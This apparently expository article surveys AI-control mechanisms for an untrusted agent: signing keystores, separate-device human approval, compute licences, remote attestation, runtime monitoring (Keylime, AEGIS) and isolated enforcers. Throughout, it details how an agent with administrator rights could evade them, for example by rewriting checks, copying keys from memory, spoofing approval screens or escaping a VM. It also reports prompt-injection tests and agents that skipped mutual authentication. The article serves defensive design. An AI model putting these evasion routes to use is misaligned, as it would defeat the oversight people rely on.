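Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and the agent's tools don't include the command that registers a new hash. This works if a person has already approved an exact file and the agent only has to submit it. If the agent's job is to find and fix a fault, the file doesn't exist yet and there is no hash to register, so the system asks a person to approve each signature.

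### The attacks tested

In the main experiment, the documents that the agent read contained instructions from an attacker. Sambrook and Sovio tested three language models, each with 12 scenarios and four attempts at every scenario:

| Attacker's aim | Attempts | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the agent sign a different file | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
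| Have it sign another file before its real task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Have it reveal the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

For the first two aims, the key was in a keystore even when the checks were off. The attacker still succeeded in 18 of the 108 attempts made under those conditions, so a keystore alone does not prevent misuse. For the third aim, the comparison system kept the key in an ordinary file. With the checks on, the models also completed all 10 legitimate tasks they attempted.

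The 18.1% depends heavily on the choice of models. The researchers told the models to follow every instruction, and they left out a fourth model that had obeyed the attacker only once in 48 attempts. The zeros are more reliable because they follow from the design. A different file has a different hash, whatever the model does. (The keystore in these attacks was SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM. The researchers ran their functional tests on a real TPM as well, but not the attacks.)

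Another set of attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools. None succeeded when the operator had registered a hash. Without a registered hash, two models signed the attacker's file in 87% and 100% of attempts when the checks were off, and in none when they were on. However, the judging model had approved all of these blocked requests, and the system stopped them only because it referred them to a person and nobody answered before the time limit. This shows that requests wait for approval, but it doesn't show that a busy person would notice the attack.

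The judging model was easy to mislead when it worked alone. It blocked all 60 attempts to replace a contract with a file that had an unrelated name, but none of 60 attempts where the file had a plausible name. Sambrook and Sovio accept that their guarantee can't depend on the model, and they keep it mainly to reduce the number of questions that reach a person.

Speed depends on the device and on how many agents share it:

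| Test | SoftHSM | TPM chip |
|---|---|---|
| One request, fixed rules only | 10 ms | 350 ms |
| One request, with the judging model | 1.07 s | 1.41 s |
| Load test, 1 agent, fixed rules only | 46 ms | 1.3 s |
| Load test, 20 agents, fixed rules only | 168 ms | 31 s |

With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed because the agents' sessions expired while they waited for the chip. A hospital that signs a few releases a day would hardly notice the delay, but a company with many busy agents would need a faster device.

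### An agent with administrator rights

Sambrook and Sovio treat the language model as untrustworthy, but they assume that the core of the operating system is intact. Their checks run in a Python program, which an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could rewrite. The layers would then hold up as follows:

| Layer | On the agent's own machine | On a separate signing server |
|---|---|---|
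| Identity | The agent can edit the register | Holds, but identifies a key and not the software using it |
| Session | The agent can read the session keys and change the limits | Holds |
| Fixed rules | The agent can register its own hash or delete the comparison | Holds |
| Judgement | The agent can replace the judging model or its answer | Runs, but a plausible file name can mislead it |
| Hardware | The agent can't extract the key, but can request any signature | The agent can't extract the key or reach the device directly |

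On the agent's own machine, only the protection against key theft remains, and it requires a physical device, because SoftHSM keeps its keys in software, where an administrator can get at them. The agent may not need to rewrite the checks to get around them. Sambrook and Sovio warn that ordinary programs, such as the version-control tool Git, can send requests straight to the keystore. If the agent can run those programs and they use the same key as the agent, it can get signatures without passing any of the first four layers.

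The hospital should therefore connect the keystore to its signing server and give the agent no account on that server. It should also create separate keys for test and production releases. A TPM can refuse to use a key unless the machine has started approved software, but that is a different mechanism that needs its own safeguards.

### Approval on a separate device

The hospital wants a person to decide on production releases. In March 2026 IBM, the identity company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, announced a system for this. IBM's agents carry out routine actions automatically. For a risky action, Auth0 sends a request through a separate channel to the person in charge, with details such as the amount and recipient of a payment. That person approves it by touching a YubiKey, a step software can't imitate, and the key then produces a signature.

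Touching a YubiKey proves that someone was present, but not that they understood what they were approving. The key has no screen, so the manager has to read the description of the action on another one. If the agent controls that screen, it can describe a harmless action and submit a harmful one for approval. The signature will be genuine, and the record will show that the manager approved the harmful action.

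Several companies now sell approval systems for agents, and Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two. Hypr's product keeps the credentials for an agent's tools in a gateway and gives the agent only short-lived tokens, so an agent that rewrote its own software would still lack the credentials. The gateway sends sensitive requests to a supervisor, who approves them with a passkey, a key pair held on a personal device.

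In Proof's system, the agent presents the action to the user, who approves it with a biometric check. A hardware-protected key then signs the approved terms, and the receiving service can check them. This prevents the agent from using the approval for different terms. But the user is safe only if the device displays the terms it will sign, not the agent's summary of them.

Suppose the maintenance agent has fixed a fault in the cardiology displays and wants to publish the new version to the wards. A sound procedure would be as follows:

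1. The agent submits its changes to the source code. A colleague reviews them, and a build machine that the agent can't control turns the reviewed code into a release.
2. The signing server computes the release's hash $h$. It writes the description itself, using the build machine's records: "production release, cardiology displays, version 4.2".
3. The server sends the description, $h$ and a single-use number to the release manager's phone, which the agent doesn't administer.
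4. The phone displays the description. If the manager approves, the phone signs the description, $h$ and the number together.
5. The server checks the manager's signature and compares $h$ with the hash of the file it is about to sign. It then asks the HSM for a production signature.

If the hospital has the manager approve releases on a web page that the agent maintains, the agent can make the page show "test release, font size corrected" while the manager's security key signs an approval for the production release. Every later check succeeds because each one verifies only the signature or the hash. The page is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though the agent can edit it.

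Even in the sound version, the manager can confirm which release will go to the wards but can't detect a hidden fault by looking at a hash. People who receive many requests also tend to approve them without reading, and Sambrook and Sovio's prototype doesn't limit how many it sends. Registering hashes in advance reduces the number of requests, because files that someone has already approved don't trigger another one. The hospital could also make the ward computers require both the manager's signature and the server's. An agent that broke into the signing server would then still need the manager's approval.

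### Licences for the processor that runs the model

A keystore controls what an agent can sign. Other proposals would control whether the agent can run at all, by building limits into the accelerator, the specialised processor that does the model's calculations.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each accelerator. Each circuit controls something the chip can't work without, such as part of its addition or data routing, and keeps a usage allowance $a$:

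1. When the chip is switched on, $a = 0$ and the circuit generates a random 128-bit number.
2. Whoever authorises the chip's use signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and adds the licensed amount to $a$.
4. Each operation reduces $a$ by one. When $a$ reaches 0, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls.

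An agent can't restore the chip's usage counter from an earlier copy, as it could with a counter kept in software. Restarting the chip sets the allowance to zero, and an old licence doesn't match the chip's new random number. The chip holds no secret that the agent could steal, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

Petrie uses expiring licences instead of a "stop" command because whoever controls the chip's connections could block the command. But a network failure can then also stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, but an agent could then keep running for days after its operator decides to stop it. The hospital can switch off its own server, so licences would be more useful for chips in places the operator can't reach.

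Petrie estimates that each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. Including so many circuits is meant to stop people with laboratory equipment, who would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

### A slow loop and a fast loop

Someone has to decide how much computation to license. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, separate this decision from its enforcement. In the slow loop, people decide once per period whether an agent may continue, and an authority signs a licence with four parts:

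$$L = (\text{model},\ \text{budget } \beta,\ \text{time window},\ \text{policy}).$$

In the fast loop, a governor on the accelerator measures the agent's use each time the model runs and stops the model when the budget or time runs out. The governor works without a network connection, so the agent can't escape the limit by disconnecting, and a brief outage doesn't stop the agent.

The budget also has a fixed maximum. In simplified notation,

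$$\beta = D \cdot \min(\Gamma, r),$$

where $D$ is 1 if people have authorised the agent and 0 if not, $r$ is the amount of computation that their level of support would release, and $\Gamma$ is a ceiling set after safety tests. Suppose the ceiling for the hospital's agent is 50 million tokens a day. If the agent's supporters would release 80 million, the licence allows 50 million. The hardware enforces the ceiling too, so a licence for 500 million would not help the agent.

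The ceiling also limits the damage if someone steals the licence-signing key, but only if the chip applies it per day rather than per licence. Otherwise the thief could sign one licence after another. A daily limit needs a clock that the agent can't change, whereas a simple budget needs only a counter.

Chandra and colleagues propose that the people an agent affects contribute money for or against it. For each side, the system adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 each count for $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$, while one opponent who gives 36 counts for 36. This is meant to give broad support more weight than wealth. The researchers prove several results about the incentives this creates, but they have not built the system. An agent could also persuade the people who vote on its budget, a serious problem that the researchers leave open. The hospital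 could avoid the vote by having its own managers sign the licences, although the agent might still try to influence them.

### What a processor can limit

An accelerator can count its own operations to limit how much it is used, and with a reliable clock it can enforce an expiry date. Chandra and colleagues also list tool calls among the things hardware could count. That seems doubtful for an agent that controls its own software, because tools usually run on the ordinary processor. The model could write one short program that makes a thousand calls, and the accelerator would count only the operations used to write the program.

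A licence can restrict which model a chip runs if the governor can inspect the weights as the chip loads them and compare their hash with the one in the licence. The hospital's agent could not then run a retrained version of itself on that chip, which would make it harder to restore an ability that its supplier had locked. But the licence would not restrict models that the agent could reach elsewhere.

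A token budget doesn't control what the agent uses its tokens for. Suppose the agent needs 20 million tokens for a day's repairs, and a short e-mail takes 500. The same budget would also cover 40,000 e-mails to the wrong people. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that hardware can show which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether the result did harm. Their scheme for setting budgets excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. No practical budget would prevent a single production signature, because signing takes very little computation. To prevent one, the hospital needs the check on the signing server.

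### Flexible guarantees and their present state

A more ambitious proposal would let the hardware enforce rules that change over time. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, described the idea, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) set it out in more detail. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and all of the accelerator's data would pass through that chip.

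The guarantee processor could keep a running count of the computation behind each result. If three accelerators contribute $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ operations to training a model, their guarantee processors exchange signed receipts and add up the counts. They can block the next step if $X + Y + Z$ would exceed a limit. They could also require a licence for large jobs, or restrict a chip whose licence has expired to a basic set of safe tasks. To keep the rules current, a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an approved update about every three months.

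Such a processor could even require a model to run with a particular safety filter. This comes closer to controlling which e-mails the agent sends, but the hardware would guarantee only that the filter ran. The filter could still fail to detect a forbidden e-mail, and the agent could reword the text after it left the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four places to put these controls. They differ in how well they would withstand an agent with administrator rights:

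| Location | Could the agent remove the control? | What it would take to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Yes, unless a trusted execution environment protects it | Other companies can write it, so it is the quickest option |
| Firmware (built-in software) on existing accelerators | Only through a flaw, if the chip accepts nothing but current firmware signed by its maker | The chip maker's help |
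| A part added to existing accelerators, such as a new network controller | Not with software alone, if all data passes through the part | New hardware and a secure enclosure, possibly from another company |
| The accelerator itself | Not with software alone, unless the design has a flaw | 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until the new chips replace older ones in leading AI development |

Firmware looks like the most practical way to restrain an agent in the near future. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to be secure against governments. But the hospital's agent has no laboratory for opening chips, so a licence that a government could defeat might still restrain the agent.

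HSMs, TPMs, smart cards and security keys are established products, and Hypr says its approval system is already available. Sambrook and Sovio's five layers are a working research prototype. Some accelerators already encrypt data and provide evidence of the software they run, and could be a starting point for a guarantee processor. Petrie's off-switch and the full flexHEG system are still designs. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded programme to develop the technology.

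Legislation may bring some related hardware into use sooner. The US Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's claim that Nvidia representatives told him they could do this. The chip industry's association had called the requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The bill concerns a chip's location, so a compliant chip could still run any agent for any length of time.

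## Attestation and sealed secrets

The hospital's maintenance agent needs a key to read the cardiology records, and so far the hospital has given it that key regardless of what software it runs. The hospital could instead have a chip record which programs the agent's machine has started, and have a server (or the chip itself) release the key only if that record matches software the hospital has approved. The agent can still rewrite its runtime, but the rewritten software should not receive the key.

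### Protected memory and measured start-up

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor isolates and encrypts memory to protect it from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The trusted computing base shrinks to the processor, its built-in software and whatever runs inside the protected area.

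If the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine for its agent, the cloud company can't read the patient records in memory, but the agent still has administrator rights inside the machine and can change anything there. To restrict the agent, the hospital needs reliable evidence of what is running inside.

That evidence starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, taken before it runs. On most computers the TPM stores these measurements. It has 24 registers for this purpose, as *TPMSpy* (2026) explains, and no program can write to them directly. A program can only ask the chip to extend a register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

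$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end.

Suppose the agent's machine starts three components in turn. A small piece of fixed code measures the firmware, extends the register and only then runs the firmware. The firmware does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the rest of the agent's runtime. If the three measurements are $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, and the register starts at zero, its values are

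$$r_1 = H(0 \,\|\, m_1), \qquad r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, m_2), \qquad r_3 = H(r_2 \,\|\, m_3).$$

Now suppose the agent alters the operating system and restarts. The second measurement becomes $m_2'$, and the register continues as

$$r_2' = H(r_1 \,\|\, m_2'), \qquad r_3' = H(r_2' \,\|\, m_3).$$

The final value differs from $r_3$ even though the firmware and the third component are unchanged. The altered operating system could record a false measurement for the third component, but the firmware has already recorded $m_2'$. To hide the change, the agent would need an $x$ such that $H(r_3' \,\|\, x) = r_3$, and finding one would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts, and then the measuring begins again. The agent could get the right value by restoring the original operating system and restarting, but the machine would then be running the approved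 software.

The hospital's agent runs in a virtual machine, so it would use a virtual TPM. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), each virtual machine gets its own isolated set of registers. The virtual TPM normally runs on the hypervisor's side of the computer, out of the agent's reach. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor measures the machine's contents at startup, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the hypervisor for that measurement.

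### How a key server checks a remote machine

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another what it has measured. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the roles that the IETF has defined for it. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with expected values, and a relying party acts on the result. The hospital's key server could be both verifier and relying party:

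1. The approved software on the agent's machine creates a temporary key pair and asks the server for the records key.
2. The server sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The TPM or processor signs a report containing the measurements, the challenge and a hash of the temporary public key. Its signing key never leaves the hardware, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for it.
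4. The server checks that genuine hardware signed the report, that the measurements equal the approved values and that the challenge is the one it has just sent.
5. If all three checks succeed, the server encrypts the records key with the temporary public key and sends it.

The challenge stops the agent from reusing a report made before it changed its software. The temporary key stops an altered machine from using an unaltered machine's report, since only the unaltered machine can decrypt the reply.

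Sokolov tried a similar exchange with a program that imitates a TPM. The verifier accepted a valid report, detected a changed model measurement and rejected an old report sent in reply to a new challenge. It also rejected a false record of the agent's action attached to a genuine report. This was one run on a developer's computer, and the model measurement was a made-up hash. The test shows that the steps work together, but it is not evidence about the security of real hardware.

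Ordinary code has to make the decision to check. The hospital's key server, for example, would just compare two numbers, but a language model can treat a security rule as negotiable. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed that one would not check the other, against their stated policy.

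The server also needs a trustworthy expected value. An outsider can get one by compiling the published source code and measuring the result, provided the same code always produces an identical file. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, found that this rarely works. For 88 of the 115 TEE applications they examined, they could find no source code or no reference value to compare with. They could reproduce the measurement for ten of the other 27, and three of those required unpublished information from the developers. The hospital is in a better position because it can compile the approved software on its own build machine and record the hash. But if it buys the agent's runtime as a finished product, a matching hash shows only that it has the vendor's file, not what the file does.

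### Sealing

Sealing lets the hospital's agent get the records key without contacting a server. The TPM encrypts the key with a secret that never leaves the chip, and attaches a condition such as "the register must equal $r_3$". The agent's machine stores the encrypted key on its disk. When software requests the key, the chip compares the register's current value with $r_3$ and decrypts the key only if they match. The agent can copy the sealed file to another computer, but no other chip can decrypt it.

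Software can also block further access to a key after using it. A start-up program might unseal a key, decrypt some settings, erase the key from memory and then extend the register with an arbitrary number. The register no longer equals $r_3$, so nothing that starts later can unseal the key until the machine restarts.

A key server is easier to manage than a sealed key. Every software update changes the measurements, so the hospital has to seal the key again for the new version or it will lock out approved software. If an old version is later found to have a flaw, the agent could reinstall it, and the chip would still release the key sealed to that version. With a server, the hospital can prevent this by removing the old version from its list of approved values.

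### What the agent loses by rewriting its runtime

If the agent permanently replaces its harness with one that ignores every rule, the measurements will no longer match after the next restart. The server then won't release the records key and the chip won't unseal it, even if nobody has noticed the change. The agent still has administrator rights and can run any software, but its new software can't decrypt the cardiology records.

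The earlier guarantees were supposed to survive only if the agent could not change any component in their trusted computing base, $T$. Here the agent is free to change its own runtime, even though the runtime is part of $T$ because the approved software will handle the key. The guarantee therefore relies on the hardware registering the change before the altered software requests the key. The hospital must also make sure the key is not available elsewhere, such as in an old copy on a backup disk.

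Remote attestation gives cryptographic proof of what code the hardware measured at a given moment. An agent with administrator rights has several ways to run different code afterwards. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, therefore overstates the guarantee when it describes attestation as cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code.

### Code that changes after the hardware has measured it

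The agent can alter a program that is already in memory without restarting. The register then keeps its old value, and the chip signs that value when it answers a new challenge. The challenge proves that the signature is fresh, but the measurement may be out of date. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, and *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* formalized it in 2020. According to *Technical Report* (2019), which describes tools for finding hidden malicious code, hashes taken at start-up are good at detecting changes that survive a restart but largely ineffective against later attacks.

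*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes a design for small devices in which the hardware monitors the memory that holds the device's program. Whenever that memory changes, the hardware records the time in a place that software can read but not alter, and each attestation report includes this time. If it is later than the last authorised update, the verifier can tell that something has tampered with the program. This works for a sensor that runs one fixed program, but the agent's machine starts and stops programs all day, so its program memory constantly changes for legitimate reasons.

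The simplest remedy for the hospital is to restart the virtual machine every night from outside, using an approved disk image that the agent can't write to. Any change to a running program would then last at most a day.

An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions from another file. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether it runs the hospital's backup script or one that the agent wrote a minute ago. If the approved software includes an interpreter, the agent can run nearly any program without changing the measurement. The hospital could measure scripts too, but the agent can also pass instructions to an interpreter without saving them in a file. The problem is worse with a language model, because any text it reads may change what it does.

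**Prompts, memory, skills and weights.** Agents load many things after they start, including skills (packages of instructions and code for particular tasks). *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in an attested TEE can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools before a session and including all of them in the first measurement. The attestation report would then show which tools the agent could use, but not whether they suited the task or had flaws. An agent might still combine harmless tools to send data out of the organisation.

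The hospital can also hash the model's weights and the system prompt when the machine loads them, although Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure the model. The agent's memory is harder to check because its notes change in every session, so the hospital has no expected value to compare their hash with. It could give the agent a fresh or read-only memory each session, or accept the notes as unmeasured input that may influence the agent.

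Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), deals with part of this problem by measuring the components separately. When an agent finishes a task, the user receives a report with measurements of the models, the data and the agent's policy, as well as the user's own input and policy, the result and the user's challenge. A doctor could use the report to check which model produced a summary, which a single hash taken at start-up might not reveal. Because the report arrives with the result, it helps the doctor decide whether to rely on the summary but can't undo anything the agent did during the task.

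**Keys already in memory.** This is the most serious case for the hospital. The approved software requests the key, passes every check and loads the key into memory. The approved configuration gives the agent administrator rights on that machine, so it can copy the key from memory and save it without altering its software first. It can then change whatever it likes, because it no longer needs to request the key.

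Attestation can therefore withhold future keys from altered software, but it can't take back a key that the agent has seen. To keep the key from the agent altogether, the hospital would have to release it only to a measured program whose memory the agent can't read, such as one in a separate protected machine.

A similar gap arises when one agent passes a request to another. In the system that Nguyen and Husain simulated, the check covers only the first agent that handles a request, so an approved agent could pass a record to a helper that nobody has measured.

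### Measuring again, and keys that expire

The hospital can narrow these gaps by continuing to measure after start-up. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can do this. *TPM-Attest* (2026) explains that whenever the system loads a program or shared library, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register. Similarly, Intel's TDX gives each confidential virtual machine four registers that software can extend while the machine runs.

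If the agent starts an unapproved program, the register changes and the agent can't undo the change. It can delete the program's entry from the log, but the log will then no longer produce the register's value. The final value depends on the order programs start in, so a verifier normally recalculates it from the log and compares each log entry with a list of approved files.

Keylime, an open-source system, automates this. A program on the monitored machine sends signed register values and the log to a separate verifier. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a single file that is not on the list is enough to put the machine into a failed state. In a test described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in less than a second and took about three seconds in total to revoke the machine's network keys and cut it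 off from the other servers. If the hospital's agent could read 100 records a second, it could copy about 300 in that time.

This kind of monitoring is awkward here because the agent's job includes installing packages and updating software, and every new file will look like an attack unless the hospital has approved it first. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. The same researchers found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection by IMA. An automatically updated list of approved files reduces both problems, but the list and whatever updates it then become part of the trusted computing base.

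*PDRIMA* (2025) mentions two other systems that extend IMA. One measures text files, which IMA would otherwise miss, and the other makes the register's values predictable enough to seal keys to them. All of these depend on the core of the operating system working correctly. The agent can't load a modified core without IMA recording it, but if it found a flaw that let it alter the core in memory, later log entries couldn't be trusted.

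Permissions that expire quickly limit the damage possible between measurements. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes that a medical agent's machine attest itself every 60 seconds and stop all actions if attestation fails. Sharma chose this interval because each attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, too long to repeat for every action. In the paper's example, 5,000 agents together make 500,000 recommendations an hour. If a dosage limit changed just after an attestation, they could make about 8,200 recommendations under the old limit before the next attestation. Stopping on failure also lets a network fault halt every agent. These figures are estimates for a design whose speed has not been measured.

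Attestation works best when it gives the agent a short session with the records server instead of a decryption key that the agent can keep. The server can refuse an access token after one minute, but a saved key still decrypts whatever data it covered.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Attestation can also show that an agent's messages pass through a particular check. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who use an agent that somebody else runs. The agent's developer might falsely claim to use a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. Users can't inspect the agent because the developer doesn't want to publish it.

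The system measures the guardrail and leaves the agent unmeasured:

1. The developer puts a published guardrail into a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE, which records its measurement $m$.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent and handles all its communication with the language model.
3. When the agent gives an answer $r$ to a question $x$, the TEE signs a report with $m$ and the hash $d = H(x, r)$.
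4. The user computes the measurement of the published wrapper, compares it with $m$, hashes the question and answer, and checks the signature.

A valid report shows that the answer came from a system running the guardrail. It does not verify the agent's prompt, its tools or the quality of its advice. In the chatbot version, the hash leaves out the question, so the report is tied only to the answer.

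Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed report and the text of the answer, and verification detected the change in all 210 attempts. The protected version was slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a message for harmful content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
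| Answering a message from the harmful-content dataset | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking facts in an answer | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answering a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing each report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Cost was a larger obstacle. The TEE needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the whole guardrail has to fit in protected memory.

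The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. The content filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The fact-checker caught 81% of false answers, but 29% of its warnings were wrong. Nearly half of the unsafe messages would therefore pass the content filter, even with perfect proof that it ran. The researchers accept this and say that developers should not advertise the proof as a proof of safety. They also warn that a dishonest developer can study the published guardrail and design an agent to evade it.

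Jin and colleagues also warn that the wrapper and the agent share the protected area, so an agent that can run commands there may be able to bypass the guardrail while the reports continue to show the right measurement. They suggest loading only prompts that can't be executed as code and removing any flaws from the wrapper. That would suit a chatbot that answers questions, but the hospital's maintenance agent needs to run commands, so the hospital would have to keep its guardrail somewhere those commands couldn't reach.

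### AEGIS and the attestation of behaviour

The systems described so far attest an agent's software, but *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting what the agent does. The paper's system, AEGIS, is designed for research computing clusters, where many users' programs share storage and processors. It is meant to guard against an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or tool. Such an agent may still be running the approved software, so a hash of that software would not reveal the attack.

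AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. An operator can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, its network connections and the programs it starts, and a collector signs a summary every second. A central verifier compares each summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials.

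The verifier also checks for cooperation between agents. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert, even if each agent's actions look normal on their own.

The researchers tested four kinds of attack. On a real server, AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials, typically after half a second. (The attacks began halfway through the one-second interval, so this delay largely reflects the set-up.) They also replayed recorded versions of the attacks to compare AEGIS with simpler defences:

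| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with all its checks | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without its list of known attack phrases | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS with rules about file paths only | 0 of 4 |
| Filter for data leaving the network | 2 of 4 |
| Audit of file accesses | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandbox | 2 of 4 |
| Analysis of each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

The list of attack phrases is off by default, so the second row is closer to what an operator would get at first. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, and four examples are too few to estimate a detection rate. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six legitimate workflows with 42 actions. Even if those actions were typical, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, or about 70 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

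The verifier used very little processing time, but with the monitor running, stress tests that only opened files took 24% longer and those that only read files took 28% longer. Fewer than 600 bytes escaped before detection in each attack, but the test attacks sent only small amounts of data. AEGIS detects violations after they have begun, and a one-gigabit-per-second network connection can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second.

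AEGIS assumes that the operating system's core and the collector are intact, and its designers say it doesn't solve the problem of an attacker with full rights on the machine. The hospital's agent has those rights in its own virtual machine, so it could turn off the monitor or use the collector's key to sign summaries of invented behaviour. The hospital would have to observe the agent from the hypervisor, the network or the records server instead.

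### What a hash shows and what a judge adds

Comparing hashes requires no judgement, and two different programs practically never have the same hash. But a match shows only which program started. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that this is enough when a program is fixed and always follows the same steps, because knowing its code then amounts to knowing its behaviour. An agent's behaviour depends on a language model and on whatever the agent reads, so one run of the approved software may repair a server while another sends a patient's file to the wrong mailbox.

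A claim about behaviour, such as whether the agent read only cardiology records, is closer to what the hospital cares about. However, somebody has to decide what counts as a violation. AEGIS's verifier applies its rules consistently, but it can find only violations of the profile it has been given. If the profile allows all staff e-mail addresses, sending a record to a billing clerk is compliant. If a language model wrote the profile, the verifier also applies any mistakes the model made. Guardrails that use a language model to judge each message have the error rates that Jin and colleagues measured.

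The two kinds of evidence are most useful for different parts of the system. The hospital can attest a small, fixed program that releases records or signs files, because knowing the program's hash is enough to predict nearly everything it will do. For the agent, the hospital can record its requests and judge them against the policy. Attestation is still valuable there, because the hospital can measure the program that records the requests. If the agent could have replaced that program, the hospital could put little trust in any judgement based on its records.

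## Running the enforcer in a separate, hardware-isolated machine

The records server and the signing server can check every request that reaches them, but they cannot control the files on the agent's own machine or its other internet connections. For those, the hospital needs an enforcer that decides what the agent may open and keeps a record of it. The enforcer has to run close to the agent, often on the same physical computer, and the agent must not be able to change it.

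### Three places for the enforcer

If the hospital installed the enforcer in the agent's own virtual machine, an agent that controlled the kernel, the core of the operating system, would also control the enforcer's policy, log and passwords. Making that virtual machine confidential would protect the enforcer from the host but not from the agent.

The host beneath the agent's virtual machine is a better place for the enforcer. The agent's kernel can't directly read the host's memory, but it exchanges data with host software that imitates a disk, a network card and other devices. A flaw in any of that software may let the agent escape the virtual machine. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester of GPT-5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester notes that even a virtual display adds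 code that an agent can exploit. An agent that took over the host could rewrite the enforcer and read its passwords. A dishonest employee of the cloud company could do the same if the hospital rents the computer.

Some researchers want to strengthen the host. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a hypervisor that James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed for powerful and possibly hostile models. It would have hardware enforcement, fail-safes and no connection to outside networks. That isolation suits a laboratory better than a hospital whose agent has to send e-mail. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens says that some people dismissed the threat as science fiction only a year earlier.

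*Airlock* (2026), by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, instead puts the enforcer in a second confidential virtual machine. The processor isolates the two machines from each other and from the host, so an agent that escaped into the host still wouldn't control the enforcer. Some of the same researchers had already divided an agent among several confidential machines in *AgenTEE* (2026), but they did not consider malicious agents in that design.

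| Where the enforcer runs | What an agent that controls its kernel can reach | What it must break to control the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own machine | The enforcer's code, policy, log and passwords | Nothing |
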